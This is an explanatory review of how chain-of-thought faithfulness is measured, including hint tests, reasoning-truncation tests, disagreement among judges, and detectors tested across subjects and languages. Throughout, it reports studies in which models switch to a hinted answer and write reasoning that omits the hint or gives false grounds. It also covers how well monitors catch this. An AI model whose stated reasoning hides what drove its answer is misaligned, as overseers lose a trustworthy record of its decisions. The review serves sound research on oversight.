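# Whether chain-of-thought faithfulness results hold for new tasks, languages and groups of people

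## What a faithfulness score measures and what it means for it to generalise

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because it raises accuracy on many tasks, but people who oversee these models also read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. How far they can rely on that record depends on its faithfulness, which is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer.

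Since 2023 researchers have published faithfulness scores, often as one percentage per model. Most of these scores come from a few sets of exam questions, a few planted cues and prompts in English. Whether they hold for other subjects, languages and groups of people depends first on what they measure. They all measure faithfulness indirectly, because a language model computes its answer through billions of numerical operations that nobody can yet read as a line of reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) name this as a key limitation of their tests. With no separate view of the model's internal reasoning, they could collect evidence about particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that the stated reasoning matched the internal reasoning.

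### Accuracy, plausibility and monitorability

Accuracy is whether the final answer is right. If a model writes the wrong date for a treaty in its reasoning and bases its answer on that date, the reasoning is faithful even though the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues make the same point about model explanations in general in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg go further and advise against using answer keys in faithfulness tests, because a key introduces people's ideas of what the model should have done.

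Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text for each decision. The text may persuade people even though nothing ties it to the decision. They argue that human ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, since a person who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads such an explanation for a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

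Monitorability is how well a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads a model's output, can catch some behaviour. Either monitorability or faithfulness can be high when the other is low. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three language models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but it graded less accurately than a rule that always gives the most common grade (42% against 53% for the main model). Yet when Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with the stated reasoning, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals. This is modest evidence that the reasoning had something to do with the verdict, and the panel's poor grading does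 not count against it. In their other experiment, a monitor identified all the swayed answers in a set of 22 cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did too, so the monitor's perfect score did not test whether the reasoning was faithful.

Training can also affect the two properties differently. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to reason in fewer words. They scored faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, it has gained 12 of a possible 40 points, a score of 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, while a monitor's ability to detect outside influence mostly remained. Much of the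 fall came from the models answering less consistently from one run to the next, which no explanation could have offset.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the most widely used kind of test in 2023. They put a bias into the prompt, for instance through worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, and their chains of thought gave other reasons without mentioning it. Later researchers mostly use a hint, a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure in a form that other studies share in its essentials:

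1. The researcher puts a question to the model without a hint and records the answer.
2. The researcher puts the same question with a hint towards a chosen option, usually a wrong one, and records the answer and the chain of thought.
3. The researcher keeps only the influenced cases, in which the model changes its answer to the hinted one after the hint goes in.
4. A judge reads the chain of thought in each influenced case and decides whether it names the hint as a factor in the answer. The judge may be a person, a keyword program or another language model.

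The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced cases in which the judge finds that the chain of thought names the hint. If a researcher runs 1,000 questions and finds 200 influenced cases, and 80 of those name the hint, the rate is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. The test never examines the chains of thought for the other 800 questions, so the rate gives no direct information about them. On some of those questions the model kept its own answer, and on others it moved to an option that the hint hadn't suggested. On a few it may have chosen the hinted option before it saw any hint, in which case the hint could have strengthened its choice without changing the answer. In practice, the test leaves out a large share of runs. Young made 35,856 runs with hints, and the judges read 10,276 influenced cases.

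The acknowledgement rate also doesn't show how often the model is influenced. A second model with 20 influenced cases and 8 acknowledgements has the same 40% score, but it changes its answer without acknowledging the influence in 12 of every thousand questions, compared with 120 for the first model. Readers need both the influence rate and the acknowledgement rate to know how often hidden influence occurs.

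Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. A model may therefore switch to the hinted option by chance and be wrongly counted as influenced by the hint. If this happened in 20 of the 200 changes, a faithful chain of thought would have no hint to report in those 20, and the rate among the other 180 could be as high as 80 ÷ 180, about 44%. Young reduced the problem by making the model choose its most likely next word each time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead adjust their monitorability score for the share of hinted answers that the hint did not cause.

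### Tests that alter the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the chain of thought. They sampled 100 chains per question from a large assistant model on eight multiple-choice datasets, split each chain into sentences, and tried four alterations.

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought after each sentence, starting from an empty chain, and asked the model for an answer at every cut. If the answer is the same at every cut, the reasoning did not change it. In the added-mistakes test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the question states that 24% of television owners in an imaginary population own at least four sets. The altered reasoning changed this to 20%, and the model carried the error through to a result of 6%, which was not among the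 options. It then chose 4.67% instead of its earlier, correct answer of 7.2%. For both tests, they plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the error, and used the area above the curve as the score. A low score means the answer was settled early. The early-answering scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 across the eight question sets.

The filler test checks whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more text over which to compute, whatever the text contains. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, which did not raise accuracy. The paraphrase test checks whether the wording carries information in a code that people cannot read. They had another model, which could not see the question, reword the start of the reasoning before the original model continued, and accuracy hardly changed.

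A changed answer means different things in these tests. It is evidence that the model used its reasoning if the change follows a cut or an added mistake, but it would be a reason to doubt the reasoning's faithfulness if it follows a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Tests that share a name can also measure different things. Lanham and colleagues used filler to look at accuracy, whereas *CASE* (2026) measures the share of answers that change when filler replaces the chain of thought, and treats a higher share as more faithful.

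The cutting and corrupting tests measure reliance, which is how far the answer, or the model's confidence in it, changes when someone cuts or alters the chain of thought. Low reliance does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model may reach the answer to an easy question at once and then correctly state its grounds, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. High reliance does not prove faithfulness either, since it may partly reflect the strangeness of the altered text. They suspected this effect when long runs of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. Where to cut or plant an error also becomes part of the test when chains are long, as they are in modern models. The chains in their 2023 study averaged four sentences, while the median lengths for Young's 12 models ran from 827 to 3,818 tokens, the word fragments that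 models process.

### Why reliance and acknowledgement can diverge

Suppose the prompt says that a professor favours B. The model writes a page of reasoning that raises strained objections to A, C and D, never mentions the professor, and concludes B. If the page is replaced with dots, the model goes back to answering A. Reliance is high because the answer depended on the page, but acknowledgement is nil, even though the hint changed the answer by distorting the reasoning. A model can also acknowledge the hint without relying on its reasoning, as when it writes that it will defer to the professor but would have answered B with no reasoning at all.

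Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested for the bent-reasoning case. Write p(x, c) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees prompt x followed by reasoning c. Let x′ be the prompt with the hint and c′ the reasoning that the model writes under the hint. They compared two effects:

- direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c), which adds the hint and keeps the old reasoning;
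- indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c), which leaves the hint out and inserts the reasoning written under it.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the indirect effect of a professor hint, meaning its effect on the answer through the chain of thought, in cases where the chain did not name the hint. The effect was distinguishable from zero for all three of their smaller models on all three question sets, so reasoning that omits a hint can still transmit part of its influence. The judge that sorted the chains was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their other tests on cases where the hint's words were entirely absent, and those findings held.

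In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) require faithful reasoning to be sufficient, complete and necessary. Reasoning is sufficient if the chain of thought leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer once the chain of thought is known, and necessary if changing the chain of thought changes the answer. The hint test checks completeness for one planted piece of information, and cutting or corrupting the reasoning checks necessity. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because reasoning can be necessary and still leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer.

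Jia and colleagues also found that two measures disagreed. When a hint influenced the answer, one model acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and another 54.3%. Yet when they blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, the model that acknowledged hints more often changed its answers less. They attribute this to a bias in the blocking measure, and another of their necessity measures, based on gradients, ranked the models in the expected order. Two models are too few to tell whether the disagreement is real or comes from that bias.

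Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. Jia and colleagues consider such a chain of thought incomplete and therefore not fully faithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short text must leave things out, and that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. In their results, one small model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions, though mentions of metadata or black-square cues rose little with repeated attempts. This suggests that omissions often result from selecting what to include. But someone who reads a single chain of thought cannot see an acknowledgement that appears only in another sample, so the rate in single samples is more relevant for oversight. Whether the model relied on the text to reach its answer is a different question, so reliance and acknowledgement of the hint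 should have separate names and scores.

### A score with four indices

Jacovi and Goldberg called for grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input, instead of pronouncing a method faithful or unfaithful. One way to follow them is to write the score as

F(m, c, t, j)

where m is the model, c the condition, t the test and j the judge. A condition is one setting in which researchers measure faithfulness, such as one language, subject, hint type or group of people. For the hint test, F is the probability that judge j finds the hint named in the chain of thought, given that the model changed to the hinted answer, for questions drawn from condition c. For early answering it is the probability that the answer changes at a given cut, and the judge shrinks to a program that compares two letters.

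The judge needs its own index because changing the judge alone can change the score. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three judges to the same influenced cases and obtained overall faithfulness rates from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Without the indices, scores that measure different things look comparable. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for a model of the same name. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the newer hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge applied a broader standard. These are changes in c, m and j respectively, and nobody can say how much of the 36-point gap each one explains.

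A single score can also combine very different rates. Suppose that 150 of the 200 influenced cases in the invented test were history questions and 50 were chemistry questions, and that the model acknowledged the influence in 75 of the history cases and 5 of the chemistry cases. The rates are 50% for history and 10% for chemistry, which combine to give the reported 40%. If the influenced cases had been split evenly between the subjects, the same rates would have given a score of 30%.

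### Three senses of generalising

Generalising can mean that a score holds for new questions of the same kind, with the model, test, judge and condition unchanged. If the 200 influenced cases are a random sample, ordinary statistics gives a 40% rate a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 47%, and more questions will narrow it. Young sampled 300 questions evenly across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and added 198 graduate-level science questions. A rate from that sample supports predictions only about further questions from those collections, with the same hints and the same mix.

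Generalising may also mean that the score holds in a specific new condition, such as in Swahili when it was measured in English, or for medical advice when it was measured on exam questions. Testing more English questions cannot show that a score holds in Swahili, because the interval describes only sampling error within English. Languages differ in resource level, the amount of text that exists for models to learn from, usually counted in tokens, and a model may reason differently in a language it has seen little of. The direct way to find out is to run the test in the new condition. The result is most informative if that is a held-out condition, one that nobody used to design, tune or select the model, the training method or the test. Even then, a hint may sway the model on different questions in Swahili than in English, so equal acknowledgement rates can describe quite different sets of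 cases.

The most ambitious claim is that a score holds in conditions nobody has listed. Anyone releasing a model to the public would like to know whether it does, since users will bring situations that no tester planned. Sampling theory could support the claim if the tested conditions were a random draw from some population of conditions, but researchers choose theirs because a question set exists or a hint is easy to write. Planted hints are also a doubtful sample of what goes wrong unprompted. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes detectors trained on a model's internal activity. Detectors trained on examples where the model was told to reason unfaithfully worked well on similar examples in all seven models, but failed on reasoning that annotators had marked as unfaithful. Detectors trained on hint tests did work on the annotated cases, but only for some models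 and some sources of data.

A more modest approach is to specify a set of conditions S and estimate worst-case faithfulness, the lowest true faithfulness under any of them. This is the minimum of F(m, c, t, j) for c in S. Estimating a minimum has its own difficulties, and the result depends on who chooses the set. The result is also open to selective testing, which means choosing conditions, cases, judges or samples in a way that changes the reported score.

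A claim about unlisted conditions also has to specify a level of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness everywhere will probably never be found, and that anyone who looks for a counterexample will always find one. A claim such as "at least 60% in every condition" could be true. A true rate of 35% in one language would refute it, but high rates in twenty others would not prove it, because the rate in another language could still be below 60%.

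## Whether different judges and measures agree

An acknowledgement rate depends on a judge, which can make more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose a model names the hint in 60% of influenced cases in both English and Swahili. The judge detects 90% of the real acknowledgements in English but only 60% in Swahili, and in both languages it wrongly reports one in 5% of the chains of thought that contain none. The reported rate will be 56% in English and 38% in Swahili, an 18-point difference that comes entirely from the judge.

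In symbols, let p be the true share of influenced cases that name the hint, s the share of real acknowledgements that the judge catches, and f the share of the remaining cases in which it raises a false alarm. The reported rate is

r = s·p + f·(1 − p), which rearranges to p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f).

Researchers can therefore correct for a judge's errors, but only if they know s and f in each condition, and to learn them people have to label a sample of chains there by hand. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 influenced cases and checked two language models against them as judges. The percentages they report imply these counts:

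| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people both found an acknowledgement | 5 | 4 |
| Only the judge did | 9 | 1 |
| Only people did | 11 | 12 |
| Neither did | 75 | 83 |
| Acknowledgement rate according to the judge | 14% | 5% |
| Acknowledgement rate according to people | 16% | 16% |

The gpt-oss-20b judge's overall rate of acknowledgements was close to the right one, although it found only 5 of the 16 that people found. GPT-4o agreed with people in more cases, but its overall rate was much further off. A judge that never found an acknowledgement would have agreed with people in 84 cases, four more than gpt-oss-20b did. So neither a judge's accuracy nor a plausible total shows that it can compare conditions. The gpt-oss-20b judge found 31% of real acknowledgements (s) and wrongly reported one in 11% of the other cases (f). At those rates, a real difference of 10 points between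 two languages would appear as a difference of 2. Both rates are rough estimates. Because the sample has only 16 real acknowledgements, the 95% interval around 31% runs from about 14% to 56%.

### Three judges on the same cases

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young varied only the judge. Three judges assessed the same 10,276 influenced cases from 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

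- A keyword program searched for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase about what the professor suggested. It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A combined judge used the same patterns and passed the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. It found an acknowledgement in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

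Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the combined judge and Sonnet 4. The 95% interval is 81.9% to 83.3% for the combined judge and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet 4, so testing more questions would not close the gap.

Young attributes most of the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In a typical disputed case, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword program counts the mention, while Sonnet 4 treats the chemistry as the stated reason and records no acknowledgement. Young regards both readings as defensible. But in all these cases the model gave a different answer before the hint was added, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false in most of them. When it is false, the chain still shows that the prompt contained a professor's opinion,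 but it misleads readers about why the model chose B. Faithfulness concerns why the model chose its answer, so the criterion given to Sonnet 4 fits these cases better.

However, Sonnet 4 was more lenient than the combined judge on metadata hints, which place the answer in data attached to the question. Sonnet 4 alone found an acknowledgement in 297 cases, and the combined judge alone found one in 151. In one example, Sonnet 4 accepted a vague remark about the "expected format" as a reference to the hint. That may be a sensible reading or a mistake, and Young had no human labels to check it against.

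Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share a of cases, and their overall rates would make them agree on a share e by chance, then

kappa = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e),

so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. For sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, the combined judge and Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of 2,034 cases. The combined judge found an acknowledgement in almost every case, so chance alone would give about 53.7%, and kappa is only 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the combined judge was the one that found the acknowledgement. For grader hints, which reveal the answer through material used to mark the question, kappa was 0.42. The two rates differ by only 3 points there, partly because 313 disagreements in one direction offset 230 in the other.

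The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between conditions. The models acknowledged sycophancy hints more often than grader hints when scored by the combined judge (97% against 81%), but less often when scored by Sonnet 4 (54% against 78%). The keyword program cannot resolve this disagreement because its published rates by hint type average about 82%, which does not match its overall rate of 74.4%.

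Rankings of models change too:

| Model | Combined judge | Rank | Sonnet 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 4 | 74.8% | 5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The judges agree on which model is worst but differ considerably in how they rank the models in the middle. Changing only the judge moves the rate for DeepSeek-R1 by 20 points, more than half of the 36-point gap between Young's figure and Chen and colleagues' figure.

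Some of the disagreement may come from how much of the reasoning each judge read. Young cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, before the panel saw it. The wordiest of these models had a median chain almost four times as long. If such a model acknowledged the hint near the end of a long chain, in words that no pattern matched, the panel could not find it. The panel's sensitivity therefore varies with the length of the reasoning, which is likely to vary with subject and language.

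Young recommends that researchers apply at least two judges and report the range. Researchers comparing conditions also need to check that the difference has the same sign under each judge.

### Whether omitting a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Young's judges apply different standards, but each counts a chain as unfaithful if it finds no acknowledgement of the hint. In a July 2026 paper at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, Zaman and Srivastava reject this because they think an incomplete account can still be accurate in what it says. They add that the test gives the hint priority over other factors because the tester planted it. A chain can pass by mentioning a hint that had little effect, or fail by omitting the hint even if it describes the other factors correctly.

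To support this, they applied two other measures to the chains that failed the hint test. In the filler test, a chain passes if replacing it with dots changes the answer. In the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then asked for an answer without a chain of thought. A chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes that answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, between 18% and 61% of the failed chains passed the filler test, depending on the hint and the question set. Of the failed chains that qualified for the unlearning test, between 57% and 97% passed it.

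These results show that the answers often depended on the text or on knowledge expressed in it. The text may still have misstated why the model switched, because reasoning distorted by a hint can also determine the answer. The measures also vary across conditions at least as much as the hint test does. With a professor hint, 45% of the failed chains from Google's gemma-3-4b passed the filler test on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. None of the 83 failed chains passed it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

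The hint test also records empty chains as unfaithful reasoning, because they name no hint. When Llama-3-8B received metadata hints on ARC-Easy, 1,123 of its chains failed the hint test. Only 109 of those were usable for the filler test, largely because many of the others were empty or consisted of repeated end markers.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument rests on repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint because it has to select, they reason, some of its other attempts should include it. They drew 128 chains per question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of those name the hint, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one acknowledgement is

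faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over questions,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of 100 chains name the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%. The small model that came close to 90% in 16 attempts with professor hints was gemma-3-4b, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. At 32 attempts a much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, passed 80%. Qwen-3-32B improved with more attempts even under metadata hints and black-square hints, which mark the answer with a symbol, where most curves stayed flat.

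Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@k merely selects runs that are faithful by chance. They reply that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting and not random faithfulness, and that random faithfulness would make the curves for all hint types grow in a similar way. Neither reply holds up, because faithful@k cannot fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions, and different starting rates produce very different curves by chance alone. In single runs on ARC-Easy, gemma-3-4b acknowledged the professor hint in about 17% of influenced cases and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If every attempt were an independent draw at those rates, 16 attempts would give about 95% and 7%, close to the contrast that Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence against chance.

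In the hand-labelled sample, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, raised a false alarm in about 11% of chains without an acknowledgement. If its errors were independent across attempts, it would report at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts about 84% of the time for a model that never acknowledged anything. Its errors on the same question are probably correlated, and the flat metadata curves show that it rarely raised false alarms there, but the professor curves could still be too high. Zaman and Srivastava's reruns on chains without the hint's words protect the filler and unlearning results from missed acknowledgements, but they don't address false alarms in faithful@k.

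The case for requiring a chain of thought to acknowledge a planted hint starts from the fact that adding the hint changed the answer. An explanation has to leave some influences out, but it should include the one that decided the answer. Besides leaving out the hint, the chains that Zaman and Srivastava print would give readers a wrong idea of why the model answered as it did. In one, the model takes "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear, which helps it reach the hinted option. In another, it does not discuss glaciers and grasslands, options it had considered when reasoning without the hint.

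A model that acknowledges a hint may still be unfaithful, since it could learn to mention every suspicious cue and misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava accept the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, which is its best use. Even then, the acknowledgement rate can drop in a new condition for different reasons. If it drops in Swahili because the model writes shorter chains and mentions less of everything, longer reasoning might restore it. If the model writes just as much but gives other reasons instead, more text will not help. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to report the length of the chains and the reasons given in them.

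### Judges against human labels

Disagreement between judges does not show which is right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Annotators had marked 1,303 of these chains for both whether the reasoning was faithful and whether the answer was correct.

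The study scores each measure by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the measure gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how many errors a detector makes at a given cut-off.

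The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the options and the chain but not the correct answer, and rated each chain from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall, but it worked much less well on incorrect answers (0.679) than on correct ones (0.830). Within single models, its AUROC on incorrect answers was lower still, between 0.60 and 0.66.

Measures that delete or compare parts of the reasoning did worse. When the answer was wrong, none of them separated faithful from unfaithful chains detectably better than chance. A step-removal measure, which averages how much the probability of the answer changes when a step is removed, scored 0.349 overall and 0.333 on correct answers. Both scores are below chance, so the measure tended to rate faithful chains as less faithful than unfaithful ones. The study plausibly suggests that a model that can really solve a problem will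 recover the answer after losing a step, while a justification built for a predetermined answer stops supporting it. High reliance on individual steps would then be a sign of unfaithful reasoning on these questions, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the measure.

Annotators marked 233 of the 514 chains with wrong answers as unfaithful (45%), but only 107 of the 789 with correct answers (14%). If a model had these same rates in two languages but answered 80% of questions correctly in English and 50% in the other language, its overall share of unfaithful chains would be about 20% in English and 30% in the other language. The judge would also see more of the cases on which it is weakest. Comparisons between subjects or languages of unequal difficulty should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect answers.

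The annotators may have been influenced by correctness themselves. They plausibly knew which answers were wrong, and a wrong answer can make the reasoning before it look dishonest. The weaker detection on incorrect answers persisted under a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, so it did not depend on the labelling scheme that combined correctness and faithfulness, though the separate label could have the same bias. The evidence also comes from one benchmark and one judge with one prompt. The fall from 0.830 to 0.679 may not apply to hint tests, because finding a named hint is easier than finding any kind of unfaithfulness. But most hints point to wrong options, so influenced cases usually end in wrong answers, and researchers should check their judges on such cases.

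### Detectors under changed conditions

In the preprint *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) test detectors, programs that predict whether a chain is faithful. They hold that a detector should keep its verdict when a change preserves the chain's faithfulness and alter it when faithfulness changes. They defined ten kinds of change, seven of which are meant to preserve faithfulness, including rewording, reordering independent steps, translation and switching models. The other three are meant to alter it, for instance by adding a cue that settles the answer. With 750 questions, ten versions of each and two models, they produced 15,000 chains and kept 14,996.

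Mohammad and colleagues compared five existing types of detector with their own, also called SIFT, which tracks the model's internal states across layers and reasoning steps and gives no verdict when its confidence is low. The table shows each detector's AUROC in its original setting and in three new ones. The last columns show the share of verdicts that changed when they should not have, and how much of that instability the researchers attribute to random seeds, the arbitrary starting values used in training a detector.

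| Detector looks at | Original | New subject | New model | New language | Verdicts changed | Part due to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31.0% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Internal states at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25.0% | 30% |
| A mix of features of each case | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27.0% | 30% |
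| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28.2% | 82% |
| Internal states throughout (SIFT) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10.2% | 27% |

Mohammad and colleagues preregistered five hypotheses, and they report support for the one predicting that existing detectors lose at least 0.15 AUROC in new conditions. All five existing detectors lose that much when the language changes, but on a new subject the detector based on attention loses only 0.05 and the one based on last-layer states loses 0.09. The paper's summary figure for the attention detector is an average over the three new settings, while for the other four it is the loss in the new language. The fall from 0.77 to 0.48, the kind of result that is often quoted, also applies only to the attention detector. The study tested only English and Turkish.

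The headline claim is that random seeds, rather than the changed conditions, cause over 80% of the instability. The table supports this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, at least 70% of the instability comes from the changed conditions. In four rows, the part due to seeds is exactly 30% of the total to three decimal places, which would rarely happen with four separate measurements. The seeds in this experiment also concern the training of a detector, so the claim doesn't apply to a fixed keyword program, which returns the same verdict every time.

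Mohammad and colleagues hypothesized that at least 25% of verdicts would change, but rejected this after subtracting the changes due to seeds. They give the worst case as 5.0%, for the attention detector, although their table shows 21.7% for the detector based on mentions of the cue. Both figures are below 25%, so the rejection stands. They also hypothesized that detectors would agree poorly with one another, and found a kappa of 0.38, but compared only two detectors.

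Mohammad and colleagues report that the remaining two hypotheses failed. SIFT did not clearly beat its rivals, and it gave verdicts on only 49% of chains, when they had predicted reliable verdicts on at least 60%. Its narrow lead is also doubtful. They report a combined score of 0.72 for SIFT and 0.71 for a simpler detector averaged over four training runs. But they define the score as the share of chains that receive a verdict multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so SIFT could not have scored above 0.49.

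Mohammad and colleagues made unfaithful chains by planting a decisive cue that the chain did not mention, and had experts audit the results. The experts agreed well (a kappa of about 0.80), but the labels depend on the assumption that omitting a cue makes a chain unfaithful, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. The results for two of the three changes meant to alter faithfulness also rest on only three pairs of chains each.

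It is also unclear what signal the detector, SIFT, used for closed models. SIFT needs a model's internal states at every layer, but the paper reports AUROC values of 0.76 for Claude-3 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, which it lists as accessible only through company interfaces that do not return those states. The limitations section describes all eight models as white-box (open to internal inspection), yet the stated design of 750 questions in ten versions for two models accounts for every chain, leaving none for the other six. Until Mohammad and colleagues explain the source of these figures, the results for closed models and the comparison of eight models should not count as evidence.

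Their method of separating the effect of language from the effect of retraining is more useful than their numbers. Before attributing a changed verdict to Turkish, researchers can retrain the detector with another seed and count how often its verdict on the English chain changes. With a language-model judge, they can run the judge again on the same chain instead.

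## Different tasks, subjects and hints

A faithfulness score can change a lot when only the questions differ and the model, test and judge stay the same. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues showed this for reliance by cutting and corrupting one assistant model's reasoning on eight collections of multiple-choice questions. In the table, a reliance of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Reliance (reasoning cut) | Reliance (mistake added) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
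|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA, logic from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
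| ARC Challenge, harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% in OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest rate of changed answers, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. Accuracy without reasoning was a better predictor, since answers changed less often on datasets where the model was more accurate without reasoning, except for TruthfulQA.

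Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its reasoning most when it could not solve the task without it. They tested this on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, which let them control the difficulty. Reasoning changed the answer more often on harder sums for models of the same size, and larger models relied on it less on the same sums. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters also changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Reliance therefore depends on how hard a task is for a particular model. A high reliance score for algebra in 2023 is a poor guide to a newer model that can do the same algebra without reasoning.

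### Easy and hard questions

The best-known acknowledgement rates also come from questions that differ in difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard for non-experts to guess. Across six types of hint, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25%. As Young notes, the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

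If a model acknowledges fewer hints on GPQA than on MMLU, the reason could be harder questions or different subjects, since GPQA contains only science and MMLU also covers the humanities and social sciences. The cases counted as influenced by the hint may also differ, because a model that is unsure of its answer changes it more easily for reasons unrelated to the hint.

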